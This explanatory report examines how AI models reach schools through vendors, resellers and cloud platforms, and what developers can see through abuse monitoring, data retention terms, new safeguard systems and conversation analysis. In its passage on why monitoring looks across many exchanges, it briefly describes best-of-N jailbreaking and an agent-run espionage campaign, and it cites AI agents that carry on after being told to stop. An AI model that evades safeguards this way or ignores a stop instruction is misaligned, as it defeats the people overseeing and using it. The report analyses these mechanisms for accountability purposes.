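# Developer accountability for AI models that reach schools through other companies

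## How does an AI model get from its developer to a school?

Developer accountability in education concerns what the company that trained an AI model must answer for when pupils and teachers use the model in another company's product. A school that adopts an AI maths tutor often signs a contract with the company that made the tutor or with a reseller. The model's developer may have no contract with the school and may never learn that the school exists. People disagree about whether this lack of direct contact should reduce the developer's accountability, and the disagreement is hard to follow without knowing who is involved between the developer and the school.

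A developer is the company that trains a model and sets the terms on which others may use it. OpenAI develops the GPT models, Anthropic develops Claude, and xAI develops Grok. An intermediary is any company or body between the developer and the school. Downstream use is everything people do with a model after it leaves the developer's own products. In *AI Supply Chains*, Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) describe this arrangement as a network of organisations that contribute models, datasets and services to a finished product. They think the division of labour is mostly beneficial because it cuts costs and lets firms specialise (a tutoring company does not have to train its own model). They also think it makes it less clear who is responsible for what.

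### The routes

The shortest route is a licence directly from the developer, with school staff logging in to the developer's product. Rwanda's education agreement with Anthropic comes close to this. It included 2,000 Claude Pro licences for educators, according to Anthropic's account of a later memorandum with the government. But Anthropic dealt with ministries, so a direct licence does not necessarily mean that anyone at the developer spoke to a school.

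A vendor builds a product on a developer's model and sells it to schools. The vendor's software sends text to the model and receives replies through an interface called an API. ALX, an African technology training provider, built a learning companion called Chidi on Claude. ALX says over 200,000 learners have received Chidi, and they may give little thought to Claude when they use it.

The vendor can also buy access to the model from a cloud platform, such as Amazon Bedrock or Microsoft Foundry, which runs the model on its own servers. Outsiders can't easily tell which arrangement a vendor uses, because a product described as "built on Claude" may call either Anthropic's API or Amazon's. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) records an example from outside education, in which the Chinese internet company ByteDance got access to OpenAI's models through a licence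 for Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

A reseller sells another company's AI product or licences to use it. The nearest match in schools is in Kazakhstan, where a finance company made a deal with OpenAI to provide 165,000 educators with ChatGPT Edu, the version of ChatGPT for schools and universities, as Singer (2026) reported in the New York Times. It is unclear from this description whether the company sells the licences or pays for them. If it pays for them, it is more of a sponsor. Either way, a company that had no part in building the product helps bring it to teachers.

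Some developers publish the model itself as a file, as Meta did with its Llama models. Anyone who downloads the file, such as a vendor, a hosting firm or a ministry, can run it on their own machines. The pupil's words then never reach the developer's servers, and the developer cannot switch the copy off. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, advises policymakers to consider how a system reaches the public when they divide up responsibility for its harms. This matters for downloadable models because the developer can still improve the next version but has almost no control over copies already released.

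National programmes usually combine several of these routes and depend on a local partner, meaning a ministry, foundation, charity or company that brings a model to schools in one country or region. In Peru, a World Bank programme has been bringing an AI maths tutor and a career coach to schools since 2025. The World Bank (2026) reports that they have reached about 4,500 students in 85 Lima schools.

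El Salvador has the most ambitious plan. In December 2025 xAI (2025) announced that it would deploy Grok in more than 5,000 public schools over two years, reach over a million students, and develop the tutoring system jointly with the government. It is less clear what the schools have received. *Nayib Bukele asegura que escuelas con tutores de IA alcanzaron el nivel* (Minero, 2026) reports that President Bukele said in September 2026 that a pilot with AI tutors had run in 171 schools for a little over a year, that the programme had since spread to more than 1,000, and that it would reach every public school within 18 months. The pilot therefore began in mid-2025, months before xAI's announcement, so some of the tutoring may not have used Grok.

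*How El Salvador Is Using AI Tutors to Transform Public Education*, from the news site El Salvador in English (2026), lists Grok, Kira Learning and I Hate Flying Bugs as the tools' developers without specifying what each one does. The site is small, so the list deserves some caution. The World Bank (2026), which supports the wider reform, approved a programme for grades 2 to 11 in March. *El Salvador lleva la IA a 1.000 escuelas para transformar el aprendizaje*, from the magazine Estrategia & Negocios (2026), traces the reform back to ten schools in 2024 and gives its target as about 500,000 students, half of xAI's figure. A parent in San Salvador who objected to something a tutor wrote could not tell from these accounts whose model wrote it.

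Credit is as hard to assign as blame. The 1,198 students tested in the pilot scored close to the German and Swedish averages, but Bukele himself warned against attributing this to the AI tutors alone, because the programme also included teacher training, materials and connectivity.

Rwanda's programme has a clearer division of labour. Anthropic supplies Claude, ALX built Chidi on it, and two ministries are deploying Chidi in the national education system, according to Anthropic's November announcement (Anthropic, 2025). The headline figure of "hundreds of thousands of learners" covers ALX's students across Africa. Anthropic describes the beneficiaries as university graduates and young professionals, along with Rwandan teachers who use the tool to plan lessons. Within Rwanda's public education system, the programme reaches up to 2,000 educators and some civil servants, according to *Rwanda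 launches landmark AI learning program*, a notice on Africa.com. Because these users are mostly adults, Rwanda is a weaker precedent than El Salvador for children's use of AI.

### One pupil's message

In a simplified, invented example, a tutoring company builds a maths tutor on a developer's model, which it accesses through a cloud platform. A regional reseller sells the tutor to a district of 40 schools. One evening, a 13-year-old girl who is stuck on a worksheet types "i cant do this and i dont want to be here anymore". She might be talking about the worksheet or school, or she might be having suicidal thoughts.

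Her message goes first to the tutoring company's server, which identifies her by an account number and a year group. The server puts a system prompt before the message, which is a set of standing instructions that the vendor gives the model and the pupil usually does not see. Here, the instructions are to be a patient maths tutor, withhold final answers and stay on the subject. The server adds the earlier part of the conversation and sends everything through the API to the cloud platform, where the model produces a reply. The reply travels back the same way, the tutoring company keeps a copy, and the girl reads it a few seconds after pressing enter.

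The exchange may go through abuse monitoring on the way, which means automated and sometimes human checks of prompts and replies for breaches of the rules of use. Monitoring can rely on a classifier, a smaller model that labels a conversation, for instance as a possible sign of self-harm. The tutoring company may have arranged zero data retention with the cloud platform, which means the platform does not store prompts and replies after it delivers the reply. This protects the girl's privacy, but it also leaves the platform with no record of the exchange if somebody asks about it a week later. What each company logs depends on the route and the contract.

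The reseller belongs to the chain of contracts, not to this path. The contracts run from the developer to the cloud platform, then to the tutoring company, the reseller and finally the district. Suppose the developer wants an adult to supervise every pupil who uses its model. It has no contract with the district, so it must rely on flow-down terms, which are contract terms that an intermediary must pass on to its own customers. The cloud platform, the tutoring company and the reseller must each pass them on faithfully. The district has in effect hired the tutoring company to handle pupils' data. In data protection terms, the cloud platform is therefore a subprocessor, a company that handles personal data on behalf of the company the district has hired.

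The next morning, under fairly ordinary settings, the parties would know roughly this:

| Party | The text of the message | The pupil's age | The school's purpose | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School and district | Only if the tutor shows staff its transcripts | Yes | Yes | Perhaps, if the girl or a parent talks to someone |
| Reseller | No | Only the year groups it sold for | Roughly, from the sale | Only if the district complains |
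| Tutoring company | Yes | Year group, from the account | Roughly, from the district's order | Only what she does next inside the tutor |
| Cloud platform | It passes through the servers; storage depends on the settings | Only if the prompt mentions it | Only what the system prompt reveals | No |
| Developer | No, unless the cloud platform passes it on | No | No | Only if someone reports it |

The tutoring company can read the sentence but doesn't know that the girl stopped eating lunch with her friends last month. Her form teacher has noticed that but may never see the sentence. The developer, at the bottom of the table, initially has neither piece of information.

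Hopkins and colleagues draw the supply chain as a graph in which each component is a point, with an arrow running to it from each of its suppliers. A component's owner typically knows its direct suppliers and sometimes their suppliers, but generally not the whole graph, so they use *m* for the number of steps an owner can see. They are concerned with what a firm can see of its suppliers, but the same idea applies to what a developer can see of its customers. The district is four steps away from the developer. If the developer can see only its direct customers, *m* is 1, and it can see no further than the cloud platform.

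Districts also have a limited view of the supply chain behind the AI products they buy. In the United States, they do much of the vetting of these products on their own, according to the educators and experts in Sequeira (2026), *Schools spend big on AI, but struggle to know what's worth buying*.

### What public documents reveal about the chain

Cen and colleagues' mapping, released in November 2026, is the most thorough outside attempt so far to reconstruct such chains across the whole industry. Its method shows fairly exactly where a school would be left out.

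The team began with 36 developers and other large model providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI. For each one, a program searched Google month by month from November 2022, pairing the company's name with words such as "partnership", "licensing" or "acquisition". It kept up to 15 results from each general search and up to five from each extra search of TechCrunch, VentureBeat and Yahoo Finance. A language model then made two passes through every page the program could open, extracting pairs of organisations with a one-sentence description of each connection. This produced over 13,000 documents and a network of about 9,700 organisations.

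To test the result, Cen and colleagues drew 50 relationships at random and compared them by hand with the original pages. Forty-five were right in every field they checked, four had sources that they could no longer check, and one listed a deal as proposed when it had gone ahead. This suggests that the recorded links are mostly accurate, but it doesn't show how many links are missing. The team acknowledges that public documents leave out private deals, that the searches were in English and ran from San Francisco, and that coverage is densest around the big model providers.

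The reseller's contract with the district of 40 schools is a purchase order in a filing system, and nobody issues a press release about it. If a local paper did mention it, the article would probably name the tutor and not the developer, so a search for the developer's name would miss it. The tutoring company might turn up once, in a funding announcement, but for their main analyses the team dropped every organisation that appeared in fewer than three rows of data, which left 4,520. Even among the remaining relationships, about 80% rested on a single document in a given month. The dataset is good evidence about who supplies Microsoft, but finding out who supplies a classroom would require the contracts, or a duty on somebody to disclose them.

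### Accountability, liability and cause

Suppose the tutor answered the girl with "Let's try question 4 together", and suppose she had meant the worst.

Who caused the harm is a question of fact, and several parties can have a share in it. The model wrote the reply, the tutoring company used a system prompt to instruct it to stay on the subject, and the district gave pupils a tutor to use at home in the evening with no adult watching. If any of these had been different, the evening might have gone differently. Separating the shares can be difficult even with full records because AI components, as Hopkins and colleagues put it, mix more like a blended soup than like Lego bricks. They are writing about models that one firm trains and another adapts, but it is similarly difficult to separate the effects of a system prompt from those of the model.

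A party is legally liable if a court or regulator can make it pay, or impose some other penalty, under current law. A company can contribute to a harm without being liable, because the law may also require a breach of duty or a product defect.

Accountability means being obliged to explain an outcome, correct it and bear the consequences. A law, a contract or a public promise can create this obligation. If the developer had promised the district that it would investigate any serious incident, it would have to explain that reply even if the system prompt was at fault and no court would hold the developer liable. A developer that settles a lawsuit without admitting anything or changing the model has resolved its liability but has not met most of its obligations to explain and correct what happened.

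None of this works unless information passes up and down the chain. Brown argues that organisations at the bottom need to know how the system they receive was developed, and need a way to report problems to the supplier best placed to fix them. Small firms that deal directly with customers may lack the power, access or capability to handle every risk themselves. In the invented case, the tutoring company could rewrite its system prompt that same night and add its own classifier, but it could not retrain the underlying model to treat such a sentence as more serious. The developer could, but so far nobody in the chain is obliged to tell the developer about the problem.

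## What can a developer see when its model is used through another company?

A developer sees the most when a vendor calls its API directly, because pupils' messages then pass through the developer's own servers. Even then, the developer deals with the vendor's account and not with the school. When the vendor uses the model through a cloud platform, the developer may receive no text, and the platform's terms determine who keeps the text and who may read it. Those terms changed more than once in 2026, after Anthropic began to require 30 days of storage for its most capable models.

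### Monitoring on the developer's own API

Suppose the tutoring company from the invented example drops the cloud platform and buys access directly from OpenAI. OpenAI has the company's account and billing details from the start, and it collects usage statistics once the tutor is running. OpenAI calls this "system data" in its guide to how the API handles data, as it stood on November 6, 2026. System data also includes profiles of people who access the service directly, such as the tutoring company's staff. The 13-year-old isn't one of them, because the company's server contacts OpenAI on her behalf. Pupils from 40 schools therefore look like one customer, whose usage may drop during the summer holidays.

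By default, OpenAI creates an abuse monitoring log for all API use, which can contain the prompt, the reply and the labels that classifiers gave them. Because the prompt includes the vendor's instructions, someone reading the log could tell, for example, that the product was a maths tutor and might guess that the user was a child. They would not see the child's name or school unless the vendor's server had included them.

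OpenAI keeps these logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if OpenAI reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people. Some API features also store text in order to work, so two tutors that look identical to a pupil can leave very different records with OpenAI. If the tutoring company uses the Conversations feature, pupils' chats stay with OpenAI until someone deletes them. If it uses Chat Completions and keeps the history on its own server, OpenAI normally stores little beyond the monitoring log.

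Nobody reads most of these conversations. Classifiers flag exchanges that may break the rules of use, and people review some of those. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, which applies to its most capable models, staff can't read stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled route, for example after an automated flag, and a log that they can't alter records each time they do. Anthropic deletes conversations after 30 days unless its systems have flagged them or the law requires a longer period.

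OpenAI keeps the logs partly to enforce its usage policies, and the last step is to warn or suspend its customer, the tutoring company. A suspension would cut off pupils in all 40 schools at once, no matter who had caused the problem.

If a classifier flagged the girl's message and a reviewer took it seriously, the reviewer could readily contact only the tutoring company. In its guide, OpenAI does not commit to contacting the company.

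Vendors can also ask OpenAI to keep less data. Approved customers can choose between Modified Abuse Monitoring and Zero Data Retention, both of which keep prompts and replies out of the monitoring logs. Zero Data Retention also stops OpenAI from storing conversations on the features that support it. In return, the customer takes responsibility for making sure its users follow OpenAI's policies.

Both options have exceptions. OpenAI scans uploaded images and files for child sexual abuse material and keeps suspected images for manual review, whichever option the customer has chosen. It can also withdraw the options from a particular customer for particular models after giving written notice. It may then keep and read the exchanges that its classifiers flag, if it reasonably needs to do so to investigate or prevent severe risks.

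Storage location also affects what OpenAI can see. A vendor that wants OpenAI to store pupils' text outside the United States must first get approval for a change to abuse monitoring. If a vendor serving Australian schools chooses Australian storage, OpenAI's monitoring logs won't contain what the pupils wrote, apart from the suspected abuse images. If a vendor serving Ohio schools uses the default settings, the logs will hold up to 30 days of pupils' text. In Europe the difference can be smaller, because a vendor can also qualify for European storage through arrangements under which OpenAI does hold text.

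Direct licences may give the developer a fuller record than any of this. Anthropic keeps prompts and replies on its consumer plans, which include Claude Pro. If the Rwandan educators' licences use standard terms, Anthropic stores what the educators type. What it stores from learners who use Chidi depends on how ALX connects to Claude.

### What changes on a cloud platform

On Amazon Bedrock, Amazon does most of the monitoring that the developer would otherwise do. *Data retention*, a page in the Amazon Web Services (AWS) documentation, lists four levels of permission as of November 23, 2026. Under "none", Amazon stores nothing. Under "default", it follows the model's policy, which may include keeping text to prevent abuse. Under "aws_review", Amazon's staff may also read the text. The most permissive level, "provider_data_share", comes from an earlier policy of sharing text with the developer.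 AWS still accepts this setting but no longer shares anything.

Each model has a minimum level, and Amazon refuses the request if the vendor's setting is lower. Setting a higher level has no effect. The minimum for Claude Opus 4.8 is "none", so Amazon doesn't keep its text even if the account would allow it. The minimum for Claude Fable 5 and its successors, Fable 5.1 and 5.2, is "aws_review", and Amazon keeps their prompts and replies for up to 30 days. A vendor can choose a level for its whole account in one region or for a single project, so the tutoring company could permit review for its programmers' coding assistant and forbid it for the pupils' tutor.

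AWS is not quite consistent about how much its staff may read. The retention page lets staff review any request to a Fable model. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* limits human review to traffic that a classifier has flagged. It probably dates from September or October 2026, because it covers Fable 5 and 5.1 but not 5.2. For most of OpenAI's models on Bedrock, Amazon keeps only the flagged traffic, again for up to 30 days, and analyses it automatically.

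If Amazon suspects a breach, it may email the address on the vendor's account to ask about its use of the model, and it may suspend a vendor that doesn't answer. If the vendor used OpenAI's own API, OpenAI would ask instead. Amazon rules out sharing the stored text with developers, but it's less clear whether it would tell Anthropic that it had suspended a tutoring company.

Amazon's customers can also buy a separate service, Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic handles the stored text itself under the same rules as on its own API. A head teacher whose vendor says "we use Claude through AWS" can't tell from this which service the vendor uses, or which company has the pupils' messages.

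Anthropic says that text stored for covered models on Google Cloud stays in Google's cloud. For Microsoft Foundry, it says only that the customer sets retention separately for each Azure subscription, and makes no similar promise about where the text stays. Microsoft also sells OpenAI's models through Azure and runs its own abuse monitoring there. Customers can apply for modified monitoring without human review, although Microsoft warned in 2025 that this may make detection less accurate. Microsoft notifies customers of suspected abuse and expects them to respond if they want to avoid an interruption in service.

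The table shows the position by route. Each row describes the ordinary terms, before any special agreement.

| Route | Who keeps the text | Who may read it | What reaches the developer | Who can opt out | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own API | OpenAI, up to 30 days | OpenAI | Prompts, replies and classifier labels | Customers that OpenAI approves | OpenAI, November 6, 2026 |
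| Anthropic's own API or Claude Platform on AWS, covered models | Anthropic, 30 days | A few approved reviewers, for example after a flag | Prompts and replies | Eligible customers only | Anthropic, November 2026 or later |
| Amazon Bedrock, Fable models | Amazon, up to 30 days | Amazon | No text | Eligible customers only | AWS, November 23, 2026 |
| Amazon Bedrock, Claude Opus 4.8 | Nobody | Nobody | No text | No need | AWS, November 23, 2026 |
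| Amazon Bedrock, most OpenAI models | Amazon, flagged traffic only, up to 30 days | Automated analysis | No text | Eligible customers, through AWS | AWS, undated, probably autumn 2026 |
| Google Cloud, covered Claude models | It stays in Google's cloud, 30 days | Unclear | Unclear | Eligible customers only | Anthropic, November 2026 or later |
| Microsoft Foundry, covered Claude models | Unclear, 30 days | Unclear | Unclear | Eligible customers only | Anthropic, November 2026 or later |
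| OpenAI models on Azure | Microsoft runs the monitoring | Human review is possible | Unclear; notices go to the customer | Customers can apply to avoid human review | Microsoft, 2025 |

The fourth row may matter most for schools. A vendor that builds a tutor on an ordinary Claude model and runs it through Bedrock can be the only company in the chain with a record of what pupils wrote.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

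Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Mythos 5 uses the same underlying model as Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards and is open only to approved partners. From that day, any organisation using either model on any platform had to accept 30 days of data retention. Customers with zero data retention agreements could keep them only for other Claude models.

The change was greatest for Bedrock's customers. With every earlier Claude model, Amazon had kept their prompts and replies away from Anthropic. According to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic*, Fable 5 worked only with the "provider_data_share" setting, which sent both to Anthropic, which kept them for 30 days and could have people review them. Amazon warned customers in its launch post that "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary".

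Anthropic's reason was that some misuse becomes visible only across many exchanges. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one will get through. A system that checks each message and then discards it can't detect the series. Nor can it detect an espionage campaign that runs over several weeks, or a thief with a stolen password whose requests each look ordinary. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites an example from Anthropic's September threat report, in which an operation targeted about 50 organisations using an AI agent that delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

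This is a good argument for storing text somewhere for a while, but it doesn't establish that the developer has to store it or that 30 days is the right period. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic spoke of "a meaningful period" and never argued for 30 days specifically.

Many of the objections came from people who had chosen Bedrock so that no developer would see their data. Chris Farris, in a critique for the security firm Securosis, argued that Anthropic had become a subprocessor with access to confidential text. Customers would have to amend their data protection agreements, update their lists of subprocessors and check whether they still had a legal basis for each use. A tutoring company might have to contact every district it serves.

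Health data raised a similar problem. InfoQ quotes a commenter whose organisation had signed a contract with Amazon, as US health privacy law requires, but had no such contract with Anthropic. It therefore couldn't legally send patients' information to Anthropic.

Farris also worried about the CLOUD Act, which lets US authorities demand data from American companies even when they store it abroad. This seems weaker as an objection to the change itself, because Amazon is also an American company, so European customers who trusted it with their data were already exposed to such demands. Farris's more specific concern was that Anthropic was working with the US government on its most capable model and might not resist government pressure.

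Customers also struggled to find out where the text would go. Amazon said the text would leave AWS's boundary, while Anthropic said on its support page that text on Bedrock would stay in AWS. Farris suggested that both could be true if Amazon stored the text and Anthropic's classifiers and reviewers read it there. Similarly, Anthropic's statement that text on Google's platform stays in Google's cloud doesn't establish who can read that text.

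The timing made matters worse because Amazon introduced the setting at the same time as the models, with no advance notice to customers' security teams. Anyone with the right key could change it for a whole account with a single command. An engineer at a tutoring company who wanted to try Fable 5 could have allowed pupils' messages to reach Anthropic before the company's privacy officer had heard of the setting. Amazon had a control that let an organisation block the change, but Farris found that its instructions were not online at launch.

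It's hard to know how many customers refused the new terms. InfoQ's account relies on Farris and a few Reddit comments, including one from a German user who called the change a "deal breaker". But Anthropic has since acknowledged in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that the companies it consulted generally understood the safety case, but that many still found it difficult to use models that came with data retention.

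On June 12, three days after the launch, Anthropic asked Amazon to withdraw both models from all users, citing a US export control directive. The request was unrelated to the complaints about retention, and Fable 5 later returned to general availability.

On August 19, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a system meant to find patterns across exchanges while keeping zero data retention. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it directly with Anthropic's policy. A day later, Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to let business customers hold the required text in their own cloud accounts. *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (Popular AI, 2026), which relayed the report, noted that the copy would still be compulsory.

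Amazon's terms also changed. Stored text now stays inside AWS, and AWS's staff do any human review, so the arrangement that caused the trouble in June has ended. Anthropic still requires that someone be able to review the text as a condition of access to the model, but it no longer reviews text on Bedrock itself. On September 1 it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which lets the customer hold the text.

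### Who receives an alert under the new designs

With EFS, prompts and replies go into storage that the customer controls, such as its own Amazon S3 account, and the customer can encrypt them with its own keys. Once the text is there, neither Anthropic nor the cloud platform keeps a copy. Automated systems then search a rolling window of recent traffic for suspicious patterns. When they find one, they create an alert called a Safety Case, which the customer can fetch from its storage or through an API. The alert contains no prompts or replies, so the customer's staff have to look up the exchanges themselves.

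Staff at Anthropic and the cloud platform can't read the stored text, even after an alert. This is attractive to a bank, because its own reviewers already have clearance to see confidential material. But the customer has to provide the staff to review alerts, as Help Net Security observes. A tutoring company with a dozen employees may have nobody assigned to do that.

The customer here is the company that holds the account, which for most school products is the vendor. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has described any way for an alert to reach a school. A district would hear about an alert only if the vendor chose to pass it on or the district's contract with the vendor required it.

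Anthropic runs the automated detection on its own platform. Pogorelec reports that on Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud provider runs the safeguards and all the data stays in that provider's environment. Anthropic has not said whether those providers tell it how many alerts there are or what kind.

Anthropic must still be able to learn something about misuse when a customer has temporary zero retention. Its *Covered Models* says that these customers remain subject to its usage policy, real-time classifiers and enforcement systems, and that Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement in response to misuse.

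OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) is more explicit about what the developer receives. The customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI gets only its category and severity, which it uses to decide whether to act against the customer. To appeal, the customer can look up the exchanges in its own records and choose to share them. If a vendor's account triggered an alert for a suspected cyberattack, OpenAI would know the type of activity and how serious it looked, but would not see the text unless the vendor sent it.

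The storage also works somewhat differently. *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a September 2026 article by the AI consultancy Convective, goes through OpenAI's technical guide. When a classifier refers an exchange or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the text and keeps it in the customer's storage for 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index entry and a reference to the location, and the customer must not delete the record early. Under EFS, by contrast, the analysis covers a running window of traffic whose length Anthropic doesn't disclose.

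OpenAI also has a variant called Private Retention, which stores encrypted text on OpenAI's servers and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. With written notice, OpenAI can impose this on specific customers that had zero data retention. So a vendor that tells a district "our AI provider stores nothing" may need to check that this is still true when it changes models.

Both designs address the customers' main complaint, since the developer's staff no longer read confidential text. But an alert that goes only to the account holder is of little use when the account holder is the one misusing the model. OpenAI's category and severity signal partly addresses this problem, while Anthropic relies on enforcement systems that it has described in less detail. If Microsoft is right that detection gets worse without human review, a customer that rarely opens its alerts will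 probably let more misuse through than a developer with trained reviewers would.

### How far the rollout has come, and who qualifies

Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that EFS was in public beta by November 24, 2026. It works on Anthropic's own platform, Claude Platform on AWS, Bedrock and Google Cloud. Support for Microsoft Foundry was still to come a day later, according to Pogorelec. The service is free, but customers pay for storage. They also have to qualify, and completing the request form doesn't guarantee access (Anthropic, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*).

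OpenAI started rolling out Private Safety Processing to API customers in phases on September 22, according to Convective. It covers eligible business and API customers. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that it doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans, so a teacher who plans lessons on a personal account doesn't get its protections.

While EFS is rolling out, Anthropic offers eligible customers zero data retention on the Fable models for "their own internal business applications", so a vendor that serves schools may not qualify. A tutoring company's use of Claude to write software could fit this description, but its AI tutor doesn't, because the pupils who use it belong to other organisations.

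As an exception, the makers of certain products built on Claude may offer zero retention to their own "eligible business customers", on terms agreed with Anthropic. A school vendor would therefore need its own agreement with Anthropic, and a public school district would have to count as a business customer. Anthropic has not explained whether a district does. For EFS itself, Anthropic has said only that it is working to support third-party products whose customers are eligible.

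The list of companies that helped design EFS gives little reason to expect a quick answer. Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators consider systemically important, and names the public sector among the industries involved. Some of the companies it quotes, such as the finance software firm Rogo, sell products built on Claude to other businesses, but none of the companies it names is a school vendor.

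On Bedrock, customers that qualify for EFS have zero data retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until December 31, 2026. After that, AWS plans to keep all traffic to those models for up to 30 days for automated checks, and EFS is meant to let customers supply their own storage and encryption keys.

A tutoring company can avoid the question by choosing a model that Anthropic hasn't designated as covered. As of November 2026, the generally available covered models were Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, and the older terms still applied to all other models. A maths tutor for 13-year-olds may not need Anthropic's most capable model. But the new monitoring then wouldn't apply to the company's use of the model.

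### Cyberattacks and poor tutoring

These safeguards target serious misuse, such as cyberattacks, rather than poor tutoring. Anthropic's listed signals for EFS include attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and signs of stolen credentials. OpenAI's examples are people who repeatedly probe the safeguards or disguise a threat as research, and AI agents that carry on after someone has told them to stop. Neither list includes anything about the quality of teaching, though the lists may not be complete.

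The argument for looking across many exchanges would apply to schools too. The girl's single message is ambiguous, but it would be much less so if she wrote something similar on nine evenings in a month. A pupil who asks for the final answer once may be in a hurry, but one who gets it every night for a term has probably stopped doing the homework. The vendor could find both patterns in its own records. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced that its new system will be used to look for them.

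A developer that ran these safeguards perfectly could still miss most of what a head teacher would want it to know. If the tutor taught pupils in all 40 schools the wrong way to divide fractions, nothing in those exchanges would trigger the monitoring.

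## How else can a developer learn how schools use its model?

Monitoring flags individual dangerous conversations, so a developer needs other methods to learn whether its model teaches fractions properly. It can analyse conversations in bulk, have the vendor check a sample, work with schools to study pupils, or test the finished product from outside. It can also make it easy for schools to complain. Developers have published most about bulk analysis, and almost all of that work covers people who use the developers' own products directly.

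### Analysing conversations in groups

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a system, also called Clio, that Anthropic uses to study large numbers of conversations without having staff read them. A model reads each conversation in a sample and writes a short answer to a question, such as what the user wanted, leaving out names and other private details. A pupil's long struggle with a worksheet might become "the user wants help dividing fractions".

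Clio then turns each summary into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means sorts the summaries into groups, which can number in the thousands. It assigns each summary to the nearest group centre, recalculates the centres and repeats this until the groups stop changing. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. A model writes a title and description for each remaining group, and a second check removes descriptions that still contain private information. The analyst sees the descriptions and the counts, arranged from broad categories down to narrow ones.

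Tamkin and colleagues don't say how large a group must be. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to extract private information from summaries like these, gives a minimum of 50 conversations as an example.

Clio seems fairly accurate for common topics. It put 94% of 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set about harmful or unethical subjects. Clio also filtered out most private information, which appeared in about 10% of a sample of 5,000 real conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final group descriptions. It is cheap to run, at about $49 per 100,000 conversations at 2024 prices.

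The minimum number of accounts could exclude schools that use a vendor's product. The tutoring company with 40 schools is one Anthropic customer. If Anthropic applied Clio's published rules to API traffic and counted each customer as one account, it would discard any group made up only of that company's pupils, even one with 100,000 conversations. Clio's privacy scale also treats details that identify an institution as private, so an analyst might learn that pupils were getting bad help with fractions, but not at which school.

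For safety investigations, Anthropic uses a version without the minimum sizes and can trace the results to individual accounts. Only a few authorised staff see these results. Anthropic also runs this version on some traffic from its own API, excluding certain customers, including trusted organisations with zero retention agreements. It has used this version to find accounts reselling access to Claude without permission, so a developer can use it to discover intermediaries it didn't know it had.

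Neither version is much use for rare events, because Clio finds patterns across many conversations. If one 13-year-old writes an ambiguous sentence about not wanting to be here, there are no similar conversations to group it with.

Researchers could use Clio, which Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights, to look for bad teaching if they wrote the right question. They can have Claude answer any question about every conversation in a sample, such as "Did the tutor make a mathematical mistake?" But a model that teaches the wrong way to divide fractions may also mark that method as correct. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* acknowledges the related problem that badly worded questions produce misleading categories and nobody can read the conversations to catch the error.

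In an Anthropic pilot, groups at Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluator METR each studied about 250,000 Claude conversations from April and May 2026. To refine their questions, the researchers practised on WildChat, a public collection of AI conversations that they could read. WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked well on it gave misleading results on the Claude conversations. The researchers could publish findings inconvenient for Anthropic, but the privacy reviews made the pilot slow and expensive. None of the three groups studied schools, although a university could presumably propose that next.

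### Who the education studies cover

Anthropic's studies of education have so far relied mostly on university email addresses. Anthropic took a million conversations from such accounts for its 2025 study of students and found 574,740 academic ones over 18 days, according to The Decoder's *Students delegate higher-level thinking to AI, Anthropic study finds*. Computer science students made up 38.6% of the users but only 5.4% of US students, so the users were an unusual group even among university students.

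For a later study of educators, Anthropic analysed about 74,000 conversations from May and June 2025. Developing curricula accounted for 57% of them, academic research for 13% and assessing students for 7%. In nearly half of the conversations about student records and academic performance, the educator handed the task to Claude rather than working through it with Claude. The study excluded schoolteachers, so it doesn't show whether they do the same. It also covered only free and Pro accounts, and its filter picked up about 1.5% of the conversations from university addresses. The filter probably missed lecturers who asked Claude to explain a difficult concept.

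Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) covers a wider range of users and draws on a continuous sample instead of a single week. It sorts conversations into work, personal use and coursework. Coursework conversations most often produced documents and reports (21%) or explanations (20%), and 11% produced educational materials. This breakdown is more informative than a count of students because producing a report and getting an explanation can affect learning very differently.

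Changes in the total are harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations on Claude.ai between November 2025 and February 2026. Some students were on holiday and many casual users had joined, so the drop doesn't show that students were losing interest.

The Economic Index also includes API traffic, but only what customers send directly to Anthropic. PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening* notes that use through Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex platform is separate, so a maths tutor that runs on Bedrock could gain a million pupils without changing the index.

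OpenAI's *Learning Never Stops* (August 2026) reports much larger figures, with more than 460 million US messages a week about classwork and homework at the peak of the school year and more than 180 million a week in the summer. It also finds that people worldwide test themselves in up to 70 million conversations a week. In 58% of those conversations, the learner made an attempt of their own, and 63% included checking an answer.

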